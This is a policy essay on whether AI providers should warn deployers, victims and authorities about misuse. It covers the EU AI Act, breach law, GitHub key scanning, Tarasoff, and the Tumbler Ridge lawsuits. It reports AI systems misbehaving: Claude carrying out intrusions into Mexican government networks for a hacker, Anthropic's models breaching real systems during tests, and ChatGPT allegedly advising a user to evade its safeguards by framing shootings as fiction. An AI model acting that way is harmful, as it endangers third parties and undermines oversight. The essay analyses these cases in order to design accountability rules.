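Neither Article 20 nor Article 26 fits misuse by an end user well. The bank's assistant can comply with every requirement of the Act and still write a convincing scam text, so the provider has nothing to report under Article 20. Article 26's rule on risks doesn't apply either, because the customer isn't using the assistant as instructed. A large enough fraud might count as a serious incident because of the harm to property, but then the bank would have to tell the provider, which already knows about the misuse.

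Both articles also apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan. An assistant that answers questions about card limits probably isn't one. The Act uses "provider" to mean whoever puts a system into service under its own name, so a bank that builds its own assistant may be both its provider and its deployer. Article 20 would then require the bank to inform itself, while the company that runs the underlying model has a separate set of duties.

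Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse, although the code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures to prevent it. They also argue that AI agents widen the existing gaps in information between model providers, system providers and deployers. The Act's duties for high-risk systems will not start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. European data-protection law already requires a company that processes data for another company to tell that company about data breaches, but this duty does not cover a fraudster typing requests into a chat window, because that is not a data breach.

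### The fraud under three kinds of notice

If the provider tells the bank nothing, the model will probably refuse some of the forty requests and answer others. The provider might block the customer's code, but the customer can then write his texts with another AI tool. What he really needs is the bank account that receives the money, and the provider has no control over that. The bank learns of the fraud when victims complain. If the provider instead suspends the whole assistant, every customer loses it and the fraudster still has his account.

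A vague notice would not help the bank much. Developers posted one such email in *False Child exploitation policy violation warning from OpenAI?!*, a forum thread from March 2025. The email told an organisation that its use had produced "a high volume of requests" that broke OpenAI's rules, and named one category, the sexual exploitation of children. It gave the organisation 14 days to comply but no date, request number or user.

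Suppose the bank receives the same email with "fraud" as the category. It searches its records for the word and finds thousands of conversations, too many to read in 14 days. Nearly all are with honest customers who think somebody has cheated them. To protect its access, the bank might stop the assistant from discussing fraud at all, which would hurt the people who most need help.

A vague notice is also hard to contest. One recipient of the OpenAI email had an unreleased app that summarised wine menus, and had not used its key for 24 days. Another used the API to extract data from transfer receipts. When he asked for an example of the alleged misuse, OpenAI replied that it was upholding the warning and would consider no more appeals. An OpenAI employee then apologised on the forum for mistakenly sending the warning to too many organisations. If the email had listed request numbers, the wine-menu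 developer would have seen at once that no such requests existed and that the warning was a mistake.

Suppose the provider sends the bank the category of misuse, the times and reference numbers of the forty requests, the customer's code, and a note that it has blocked the code. An investigator finds the conversations within minutes and sees that six strangers have paid the customer this week. The bank can hold the money, contact the six people and decide whether it has to file its own report. If the code belongs to an employee who trains staff to recognise scams, the bank can explain this to the provider. The bank still has to do its job, but without such a specific notice it has no realistic chance of acting before more people lose money.

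### Objections

The deployer may be the abuser. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers held the accounts themselves, and a detailed notice would have shown them which tasks had exposed them. A dishonest deployer could also invent end users and blame one of them, since the provider cannot check that a user code belongs to a real person. A duty to tell deployers must therefore include an exception for complicit ones.

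A provider should be allowed to withhold notice from a deployer only if it can point to evidence about the deployer itself, such as standing instructions that tell the model to write scam texts, or the same scheme running through hundreds of supposedly separate users. Microsoft's exception for "severe or recurring abuse" would be the wrong model, because a customer of an innocent bank can commit severe or recurring abuse. A dishonest employee at the deployer is a smaller version of the problem. The provider can reduce it by writing to a security contact the deployer has named, who should not be the only person with access to the messages.

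Telling the deployer could also tip off the suspect, for example if the bank then freezes his account. But the provider's own measures already tip him off, since a blocked user gets an error every time he tries again. The objection is stronger when the police want the suspect to carry on while they gather evidence. Banks already have rules against tipping off suspects in such cases, and an authority could ask the provider to delay its notice for a fixed period.

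Abusers might use details in a notice to avoid detection, so a provider would be unwise to reveal the rule or score that caught a request. A category and a reference number are enough to find the conversation, and OpenAI's alerts about agents contain little more. A hostile customer could still send many variations and see which ones led to a notice, but they can already learn the same thing faster from refusals. Notices would mainly help abusers where a provider monitors requests without blocking any, and would help them less if sent only after a review had confirmed the misuse.

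Industry objects that providers often cannot see how their models are being used. BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, raised this objection to draft US guidance that asked model developers to monitor misuse and to have distributors report it to them. A company that builds a model into its software may have promised not to look at its customers' data. There may also be several companies between the developer and the deployer, with "no direct line of communication" for reports of misuse. BSA concluded that deployers may be best placed to monitor misuse.

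BSA is right that some companies could not meet a general duty to monitor. But its argument does not justify a provider's silence about misuse it has seen. If deployers know the context best, they are also best able to use a warning.

A long supply chain is manageable if each company only has to notify its direct customer, who passes the notice on. The codes can already travel the other way. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how the company, which sits between app developers and model providers, forwards them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, even when another company's cloud hosts the model. A notice that quotes the code could return by the same route.

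### A narrow duty

A duty that allows for these objections might read:

> A provider that has confirmed serious misuse of its model through a deployer's account must tell the deployer's security contact within three working days, or within 24 hours if somebody appears to have stolen the deployer's key. The notice must give the category of misuse, the times and reference numbers of the requests, any end-user code the deployer supplied, and any action the provider has taken. The deployer may reply and ask for a human review. The provider may withhold the notice if it has evidence that the deployer is taking part in the misuse. It must delay the notice for a fixed period if a competent authority asks in writing.

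The duty would apply only once the provider has confirmed serious misuse, so the provider would not have to search for misuse, keep data it would otherwise delete or work out who the user is. Misuse would count as serious if the provider considers it grounds for a warning, a block or a suspension, so the provider would not have to make a separate judgement about danger. Raw classifier flags would not trigger the duty, because reporting them would send deployers too many false alarms.

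The deadlines are a compromise. Three working days leave time for a review and are well within the seven days that OpenAI usually allows before a cut-off. A stolen key requires a faster warning because the deployer can replace it in minutes and loses little if the alarm is false. Even 24 hours would be too slow for the fastest attacks in Anthropic's September report.

The duty does not cover requests that suggest a danger but involve no misuse. An employee who tells a workplace assistant that he is thinking of suicide has broken no rule, and he could lose his job if the provider told his employer. A school has a responsibility for its pupils that an employer does not have for its staff, so a school and its provider might reasonably agree on such notices in their contract, whereas a general duty to report these requests would require providers to notify employers too.

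## The case for warning organisations whose systems or data are at risk

Notifying the deployer does little to protect an outside organisation that one of the deployer's users is attacking. Suppose a user asks a model for help breaking into a hospital's network. The hospital has no contract with the provider or the deployer and cannot see the conversation, but only the hospital can change its passwords, disconnect a server or check whether someone is already inside. If the provider discovers the plan and closes the account but tells nobody, the attacker can carry on with another model and the hospital still does not know it is a target.

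The provider often knows who the victim is, because an attacker has to tell the model what to attack. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, the hacktivist who attacked European political parties was tracking 42 organisations and got into at least 14 of them. A warning might have reached up to 28 others before they lost anything. Warning them also takes little extra work, because the provider has already done the investigation. If the warning is wrong, the organisation's security staff lose perhaps a morning's work.

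Even a warning that comes too late to prevent a theft can limit the damage. Criminals described in the same report stored working credentials and sold access to others, so a victim that changes its passwords a week later may keep out the next buyer. The provider may also know things the victim would struggle to find out. For example, one of the hacktivist's targets had backups that were no longer safe to restore.

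### Attacks, stolen data and careless employees

A hospital's name or data can turn up in a request even if nobody is attacking it at the time. A user may paste in a stolen list of its patients or a stolen password to one of its servers. The hospital may not know about the theft. The provider usually can't tell how the user got the material, and the user might be the thief, a buyer, a security researcher or a journalist.

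Sensitive data often ends up in a chatbot for an ordinary reason, such as a hospital employee pasting in patient notes to get a quick summary. The hospital would probably like to know, but no hostile person has the notes, and a warning would mean reporting the employee to their boss. A message on the employee's screen would do more good and less harm. If the employee is using the hospital's own business account, the hospital is the deployer and can arrange for such alerts in its contract. A legal duty to warn employers about careless employees is therefore hard to justify, and the case for a duty rests on attacks and stolen data.

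### Who found the Mexican breaches

The best-documented case with named victims comes from Mexico. In late February 2026, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Claude to break into the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. The hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit said the hacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems.

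Gambit's researchers discovered the breaches while looking for traces of hackers online, when they found long, publicly accessible conversations with Claude. Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI said it had identified the hacker's attempts to misuse its models, that the models had refused, and that it valued "the outreach from Gambit Security". Neither company said when it first knew of the misuse or whether it had contacted any of the agencies. Anthropic's account suggests that it learned of the campaign from Gambit.

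Early reports said the campaign lasted about a month, but Live Science later reported that it ran from December to mid-February and hit nine agencies. Claude warned the user about malicious intent near the start and refused some requests before complying with others. But nobody at Anthropic learns of a refusal unless a monitoring system flags it and an employee reviews it. A duty to warn that began only when the provider knew of the attack would probably have done little for the agencies during those weeks.

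A warning could have helped these organisations after the attacks. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and Jalisco's government denied that anyone had breached its systems, but Gambit says that Claude executed thousands of commands on government networks. If Anthropic still has records of those commands, it could show each agency whether the hacker got in, and where. The water utility had an especially urgent reason to know because, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), the attackers also tried to reach the systems that control its equipment.

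Anthropic discovered an earlier campaign itself. In August 2025 it disclosed that a hacker had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the hacker demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities, according to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*. A victim that hears from the provider before it receives a ransom note has more time and better information when it decides whether to pay. The note arrives only after the data has been stolen, and the thief has reason to exaggerate.

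Anthropic has shown how quickly it can warn victims when it is responsible for the intrusion. In July 2026 it found that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began its review on Thursday 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day and sent notices on Monday 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and on 30 July it was still trying to contact the third.

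The July incidents were unusually easy to investigate because Anthropic had complete records of its models' actions. Even so, no one heard until after the weekend, and finding the right person to tell took longer than finding the breach. Anthropic allows itself more discretion when the intruder is a customer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* says the company notified affected organisations "as appropriate" in the November 2025 espionage case.

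### What breach law already requires

Breach laws already require many companies to tell others about lost or stolen data, but they cover almost none of these situations. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An AI provider is normally a processor for its business customers. Article 33(2) requires a processor to notify the controller "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a personal data breach, which is a security failure that leads to personal data being lost, destroyed, altered or seen without permission.

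California has a similar rule. A business that maintains personal information it does not own must notify the owner of a breach "immediately following discovery" if an unauthorised person has acquired the information, or if the business reasonably believes so, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal database.

Both rules are meant for a company that loses data entrusted to it. While an attacker is still planning to break into the hospital, there is no breach to report. Once the attacker gets in, the security that has failed is the hospital's rather than the provider's, and the provider was not holding the data for the hospital. A processor must also notify its own customer, who in this case may be the attacker.

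A request that contains stolen data comes a little closer to triggering a duty to notify under breach law. If the data is a hospital's patient list, the provider now stores a copy, so a lawyer might argue that under California law it "maintains" information that belongs to the hospital. The argument would probably fail, because the thief took the list from the hospital before the provider had a copy, and nobody has broken into the provider. Under the GDPR, the provider is handling the copy for whoever uploaded it, so it owes the hospital no notice under Article 33(2). If the request contains only an API key, breach law may not apply at all, since an API key generally isn't personal data.

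An employee who pastes patient notes into the hospital's own account does not trigger Article 33(2) either. The provider is then the hospital's processor, but it received the notes through a service the hospital chose, and its security is intact. If the employee uses a personal account, the hospital may have had a breach, because the employee disclosed patient data to an outside company without permission. But the provider is not acting as the hospital's processor, so it still has no duty to tell the hospital. California's rule is also unlikely to apply unless an unauthorised person then gets the notes from the provider. Source code and business plans fall outside both rules unless they contain personal information.

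The provider has a duty to warn the hospital if a thief uses the hospital's stolen API key to read patient files that the provider stores for it. If the thief only runs his own requests at the hospital's expense, he has not accessed patient data, and breach law probably doesn't require a notice. A duty to warn the victims of AI misuse would therefore need a new rule.

### Exposed keys and their issuers

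Some companies already run voluntary warning systems that go further than breach law. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, runs one for secret keys that programmers publish by accident. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program*, a company that issues keys joins by describing to GitHub what its keys look like. GitHub scans public code for matches and automatically sends the issuer each key it finds, along with the key's type and usually the web address where it appeared. The issuer checks the key and then decides whether to cancel it, replace it or contact its owner.

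AI providers already receive warnings of this kind. Anthropic says that GitHub notifies it when it finds a Claude API key in public code, and that Anthropic then automatically deactivates the key and emails the user. Anthropic could send a similar warning to another company when it finds that company's key in a thief's request.

This system works well because GitHub doesn't need to know who owns a key or whether anybody means harm. The issuer knows whose key it is and can revoke it within minutes. Issuers can also tell GitHub which matches were genuine, which lets GitHub measure its false positives. Few warnings about AI misuse would be this easy to check, so stolen keys are a good place to start a legal duty to warn.

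An AI provider could not copy GitHub's system exactly. GitHub automatically notifies issuers about keys in public code, but if it finds a key in private code that it has permission to scan, it alerts the people who run the project and the person who added the key. A conversation with an AI model is more like private code. Programmers often paste configuration files into a chatbot when something isn't working, and most of the keys in those files have probably not been stolen.

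GitHub advises key issuers to treat every key it reports as public and compromised. If an AI provider reported every key it saw, issuers that followed this advice would cancel many working keys and break the products that depend on them. The provider should therefore tell the user when a key has been pasted innocently, and tell the issuer only when it has evidence of theft, such as a file of keys from dozens of unrelated companies.

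### Warnings about state-backed hacking

Google, Microsoft and Apple warn users when they suspect that a government or a seller of spyware to governments is trying to hack them. Google began doing this in 2012. According to Google (2018), it was by then showing thousands of warnings a month, even when it had blocked the attempt, and was also alerting the administrators of organisations whose staff might be targets.

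Apple says it has notified users in more than 150 countries since it began sending spyware warnings in 2021. Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) reports that a single wave in August 2026 reached 110 countries. Requests for help then spiked at Access Now, a non-profit with a security helpline, and iVerify, a security firm, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *In apparent spike, Apple alerts wave of users to mercenary spyware*. The spike in requests shows that at least some recipients took the warnings seriously.

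Microsoft began to mention state-backed hacking in its warnings to users only after a damaging news story about its silence. In 2011 it investigated a campaign that had secretly copied emails from more than a thousand accounts, many of them on its Hotmail service. Victims included Uighur and Tibetan leaders, diplomats and human rights lawyers. Fortune's *Former Employees Say Microsoft Failed to Warn Victims of Chinese Email Hack* (2015) reports that, according to former employees, Microsoft's experts had concluded the Chinese authorities were responsible.

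After a debate that reached its top security official and its general counsel, Microsoft decided not to tell the victims they had been hacked. It made them choose new passwords without explaining why. The former employees thought the hackers already had access to some of the victims' computers and could see the new passwords being typed. Of the five victims Reuters later interviewed, most remembered the reset, but none had taken it as a sign that somebody was reading their email, and one said he thought that "everybody gets it".

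Microsoft said it had wanted to secure the accounts as quickly as possible, that neither it nor the US government could identify the source of the attacks, and that it had considered the effect on any investigation. People familiar with the discussions said executives had also feared angering the Chinese government. In December 2015, after repeated questions from Reuters, Microsoft announced that it would tell users when it reasonably believed a state-sponsored attacker was targeting them.

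The password reset failed because the victims needed to know why they had to change their passwords. A human rights lawyer with clients in China has to warn them, and cannot do so unless the email company tells the lawyer what happened. An AI provider that bans an attacker without telling the victim leaves the victim in much the same position.

### What a warning would contain, and what could go wrong

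A duty based on these schemes could require a provider to act within 24 hours of confirming that a user is attacking a named organisation or holds credentials stolen from it. The provider would warn the organisation or, if the credential is a key, its issuer. It would say what it saw, when it happened, which systems were involved and how confident it is. It would not have to search for victims it cannot readily identify. If an attacker had reached thousands of businesses through one software company, as in one of the thefts in Anthropic's September report, the provider would tell the software company, which knows its own customers.

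The provider might identify the wrong attacker. If a criminal used a company's stolen API key, a warning that named the account holder could falsely accuse that company. Google (2017) says it never indicates which government it suspects, and Apple doesn't name an attacker either. An AI provider can also leave out the account holder's name, because a hospital can change its passwords without knowing who attacked it.

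The provider might also be wrong about the attack. Organisations pay security firms to try to break into their systems, and a request from such a firm can look like one from a criminal. A warning can help settle the question, because the hospital knows whether it has hired anyone. The attackers in the November 2025 campaign claimed to be testing their clients' defences, and a call to one of the supposed clients could have exposed the lie. The provider should tell the hospital about its doubts, since it sees the attacker's conversation but may know little about what is happening inside the hospital's network. Google's *Government-backed attack alerts* tells administrators that an alert may be a false alarm.

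Some recipients will think the warning is a scam, because fraudsters also write to people about urgent security problems. Apple never asks for a password or tells the user to click a link in its warnings, and the user can check a warning by signing in to their Apple account. GitHub adds a digital signature that the issuer can verify. These methods rely on an existing relationship, which the hospital doesn't have with the AI provider. The provider could give each warning a reference number and let the hospital check it through a phone number on the provider's website. The provider could also ask the national cyber-response team to pass the warning on, which would help with organisations that don't answer.

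A warning may also disclose a customer's confidential text, but the hospital rarely needs a transcript, and a key's issuer needs even less. The terms that GitHub (2026) set for its programme in March allow issuers to use a report only to check the key, cancel or quarantine it, and notify its owner. Issuers may not pass the report on unless the law requires it, and they must delete the web address and similar details within 30 days of finishing. GitHub's format also allows the web address to be blank, so an AI provider could use it to report a stolen key without revealing anything else about the conversation.

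Stolen documents are harder to deal with. The person who uploads a hospital's internal files may be a journalist with a source on the staff. If the provider tells the hospital that its files have appeared in someone's request, the hospital may start looking for the source, even if the warning names nobody. A duty should therefore cover documents only when there is further evidence of a crime, such as an attempt to sell them or to demand a ransom. This would miss some thefts, but a broader duty would make AI tools dangerous for people with good reasons to handle leaked documents.

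A warning could harm an investigation if it reaches the attacker. If the attacker may be reading the victim's email, the provider should telephone instead. Google sends many of its warnings in batches, and delays some, to hide how it detects attacks. The delay is reasonable when Google has already blocked the attempt. It is harder to justify for an AI provider, because banning a hacker from a model doesn't keep him out of a hospital's network.

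California allows a business to delay notifying the data's owner if a law enforcement agency decides that the notice would impede a criminal investigation, as the law firm Mintz explains. As with notices to deployers, the agency should make that decision and the delay should have a time limit. If providers could decide, they might use an investigation as an excuse to avoid embarrassment or a quarrel with a government. Microsoft had not told the Hotmail victims when Reuters published its story, more than four years after the investigation. One of them, the former American diplomat Peter Hickman, was still using his Hotmail account.

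## The case for a duty to report to the authorities

The case for a duty to report to the authorities is strongest for threats of violence, because a warning to anyone else may not reduce the danger. A school that hears of a planned shooting can lock its doors for a day, but only public authorities can search a house, take away a gun or order a psychiatric assessment. They may also hold information that no AI company has, such as a firearms licence or a record of earlier calls to the same address. A hospital that hears of an attack on its network, by contrast, can change its own passwords.

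### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge in northern British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI later said its systems had detected "misuses of our models in furtherance of violent activities", according to The Star's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that she had repeatedly described scenes of gun violence and that OpenAI employees discussed whether to call the police, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it judged that the case did not meet the stricter threshold it used at the time.

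Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI says it found this account only after the shooting, although it has a system for spotting banned users who return, according to Q107's *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Another 27 people were wounded. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account. According to Newsday, the province's premier, David Eby, called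 the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the account without telling the police, and that there was a second account. The families allege, citing the Journal, that the safety team found a credible and imminent threat and recommended calling the police, but that Altman and other leaders overruled it. No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, OpenAI's own specialists thought the case met the company's threshold for reporting; if not, the company made a difficult judgement that turned out terribly. The Canadian Press reported in October that OpenAI is contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case.

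The two sides also disagree about what ChatGPT told her. The magazine Mother Jones reported this autumn that ChatGPT had advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and that it had praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and suggested improvements. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, and says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and advised her to seek professional help more than 500 times. After ChatGPT gave several cautious replies that autumn, she wrote that she disliked the new version and would use another AI tool. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

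OpenAI's figures help it answer the charge that ChatGPT encouraged her, but they weaken any claim that there was little to notice, because 1,800 refusals gave the company many chances to see that something was wrong. How much this matters depends on when the refusals occurred and whether anyone at OpenAI looked at them.

### The argument from Tarasoff

American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. A customer who overhears a threat in a bar, for example, has no legal duty to act on it. But courts can impose a duty on people who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, and the California Supreme Court did so for psychotherapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* in 1976.

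In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar, found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months after the threat, Poddar killed her. Her parents sued.

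The court's argument for a duty has four premises:

1. The therapist has special knowledge. He has concluded, or by the standards of his profession should have concluded, that the patient is seriously dangerous.
2. The therapist has a special relationship with the patient, which gives him a responsibility that the customer in the bar does not have.
3. The danger is to a foreseeable victim whom the therapist can reasonably identify.
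4. The therapist can take a reasonable step to prevent the harm, such as warning the victim or calling the police.

The court concluded from these premises that the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the victim, even if this means breaking the patient's confidence. California put the duty into a statute in 1985. Since an amendment in 2013, a therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

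Other states followed, though not all went as far. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it, and four that have adopted neither rule. A therapist may therefore keep quiet in 21 states. AI providers are in roughly the same position as therapists in the 17 permissive states. They may report a threat, but for most threats no American statute requires them to.

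Lior argues for extending the duty to AI companies because they may learn that a user is dangerous when nobody else knows, and most already have systems that flag worrying conversations. A therapist who warns a victim breaks a promise of confidentiality that treatment depends on, but American law imposes no comparable promise on chatbot companies. Lior argues that the duty would also help courts, because a judge could ask what the company's employees knew and whether they acted reasonably, without first having to decide whether a chatbot is a defective product.

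In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior suggests a narrow duty to report that begins only after a system has flagged a user's behaviour and people have reviewed it. The duty could initially cover only the most serious and credible threats.

### Does a chatbot company fit the argument?

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had some special knowledge, because its systems flagged the account and its employees discussed it. But knowing what someone wrote doesn't mean knowing what she will do. A therapist has met the patient, usually more than once, and can ask another question, while a reviewer reads text from a stranger. Lior concedes that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence and that reviewers may have no such training.

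*Tarasoff* also covers dangers that the therapist should have recognised, and that part of the rule is hard to apply to AI providers. A therapist's judgement can be assessed against professional standards, but people who review chatbot conversations have no settled equivalent. For a provider with hundreds of millions of users, a duty to act on everything it should have noticed would amount to a duty to monitor everyone.

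A lawsuit against Google shows why the difference matters. Jonathan Gavalas, a young man in Florida, killed himself in October 2025 after what his father describes as a romantic attachment to the Gemini chatbot. According to the father's complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it. Whether a person at Google had read any of those flags would matter under the narrow duty Lior proposes, but under a "should have known" rule, 38 flags might be enough to trigger the duty even if nobody had read them.

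The analogy between AI providers and therapists is weakest when it comes to their relationship with the people they serve. A therapist accepts patients individually, plans their treatment and can sometimes start the process of confining them. OpenAI accepts nearly anyone with an email address and can at most close a user's account. Phone companies also carry private conversations, and few people think this makes them responsible for their customers.

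Unlike a service that only carries messages, a chatbot answers, gives advice, and may talk to the same lonely person every night for months. Jacqueline Scott Corley, the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases, has called ChatGPT's responses to someone who presented herself as a minor with mental health problems "a central issue". A court could find that a provider has a special relationship with a user like that without finding one with everyone who asks for a recipe. The duty depends on such a relationship, and Lior's point about confidentiality doesn't establish one, because weak privacy rules only remove an objection to the duty.

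A user who talks about violence may not identify a victim. Lior writes that Poddar named his victim, but according to the court he spoke of an unnamed girl whom the therapist could readily identify. Nobody has established publicly whether Van Rootselaar identified a school or a person in June 2025. The B.C. government (2026) refers to "explicit, flagged threats", but it was preparing to sue.

In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. California's Supreme Court found that the county had no duty to warn, because he had threatened no particular child. A general threat to shoot people at a school falls somewhere between *Tarasoff* and *Thompson*, since a school's pupils are a much smaller group than the public but may number in the hundreds.

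The victim's identity matters less for a report to the police, though, than for a warning, because the police can visit the user, whose identity the provider often knows. A statute could therefore drop the requirement of an identifiable victim for reports to the authorities and keep it for warnings to individuals.

The remaining premise is that the provider can take a reasonable step. Reporting to the RCMP would have taken OpenAI very little effort, and the company knew how to do it, since it did so after the shooting. But a report might not have prevented the attack. In *Tarasoff*, the most famous precedent for reporting threats, the police received a report about Poddar and let him go. The therapist's failure was that nobody warned the victim. In the eight months between the ban and the Tumbler Ridge attack, the RCMP might have found weapons or got the shooter into treatment, or officers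 might have spoken to her briefly and closed the file.

Given these differences, *Tarasoff* is a good moral argument for a duty to report but an uncertain legal one. If a company's own reviewers conclude that a user is likely to kill someone, it is hard to see why the company should be free to ignore them because its product is software. But a court would have to find a special relationship that no earlier case clearly covers, and then set the limits of the duty case by case, after people had been harmed. A legislature could specify in advance what triggers the duty, how quickly the company must report and to whom.

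### What the courts have to decide

In the first Tumbler Ridge lawsuit, Cia Edmonds sued OpenAI in the British Columbia Supreme Court on 9 March 2026 on behalf of herself and her two daughters, IBTimes UK reports. Seven families sued in federal court in San Francisco in April. Students, teachers, a principal and others who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints there on 2 September. The September plaintiffs accuse OpenAI's executives of caring more about the company's public image than about public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

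British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September, together with the local school board. It wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care, counselling, and the demolition and replacement of the school. It also wants an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

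Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, found that the eight claims in the province's complaint have the same headings as the first eight in one of the April family suits. The province had special statutes to support its suits against tobacco and opioid companies. It has none for AI, so it relies on California's judge-made law, beginning with *Tarasoff*. By Sharma's count, the province's case was the 38th about the shooting in the court where it sued.

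One claim is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police. The plaintiffs must first persuade the court that OpenAI had a special relationship with the shooter or another basis for a duty. A California court would then consider whether policy factors weigh against imposing one, including how foreseeable the harm was, how heavily the duty would burden companies, and how it would affect everyone else. If the court finds a duty, the plaintiffs must still prove that OpenAI acted unreasonably in June 2025 and that a report would probably have prevented the shooting.

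OpenAI has since said that it would refer the same messages to the police under its newer rules. The families will quote this, but American courts generally do not accept a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence. The statement is more useful to a legislature, because it shows that OpenAI considers a lower threshold workable.

Another claim, negligent undertaking, does not need a special relationship. A person with no duty to help may become liable by starting to help and doing it badly. If a neighbour promises to watch a swimming pool and the parents go indoors relying on that promise, the neighbour must watch it with reasonable care. The plaintiffs say OpenAI publicly undertook to detect threats and refer them to the police, and then did so carelessly.

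The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove reliance. The parents went indoors because of the neighbour's promise, but it is not obvious that the RCMP or the school did anything differently because of OpenAI's policies. The plaintiffs could instead try to prove the claim by showing that OpenAI's conduct increased the danger. The theory also exposes a company that publishes a careful referral policy to more legal risk than one that promises nothing, so a win for the families on this claim alone could lead other companies to promise less.

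The province and the families also argue that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting, designed ChatGPT badly, and supplied a dangerous product to someone it had already banned. The plaintiffs could win on one of these claims without establishing that providers must report anything.

OpenAI responded to the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits in September with dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It argued that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). If the court agrees, the question may be decided by a Canadian judge, who would not be bound by *Tarasoff*.

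In a motion that became public with fewer redactions on 7 December, OpenAI also denies that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). In a Florida suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it similarly says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is stronger than the one it has in the Canadian cases, unless evidence emerges that OpenAI's staff had reviewed the Florida gunman's conversations too.

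No court had decided by 8 December 2026 whether an AI provider has a duty to warn. Judge Corley's order of 3 December was about whether the shooter's conversations should stay sealed. OpenAI wanted them kept secret, citing privacy, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, an American law restricting the disclosure of electronic messages. Corley replied that neither the RCMP nor the provincial government had asked for secrecy, and that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She ordered the conversations to be released on 8 December, except for the parts about making weapons and explosives. The conversations may show how specific the threats were in June 2025, which matters more to the argument for a duty than anything either side has written about them so far.

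The Canadian lawyer who writes as kylaleelawyer calls failure to warn "a real theory, and a difficult one", which seems right. The plaintiffs' best evidence is the alleged recommendation by OpenAI's staff, since it would counter the objection that nobody could have known. Their hardest task may be proving what the police would have done with a report.

### What prosecutors and the province are asking for

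Without waiting for the courts, 21 members of Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and several other companies on 3 December. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), the signatories include the district attorney of every New York City borough and the chief prosecutors of Denver and Seattle.

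The prosecutors want chatbots to refuse information that could help someone carry out a shooting, such as how to build an untraceable gun. If a user shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent, the prosecutors want the chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" that the user cannot cancel by calling the conversation a role play. They also want employees to review high-risk conversations about firearms, and companies to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. Finally, they ask companies to publish their firearms policies in one place and audit them.

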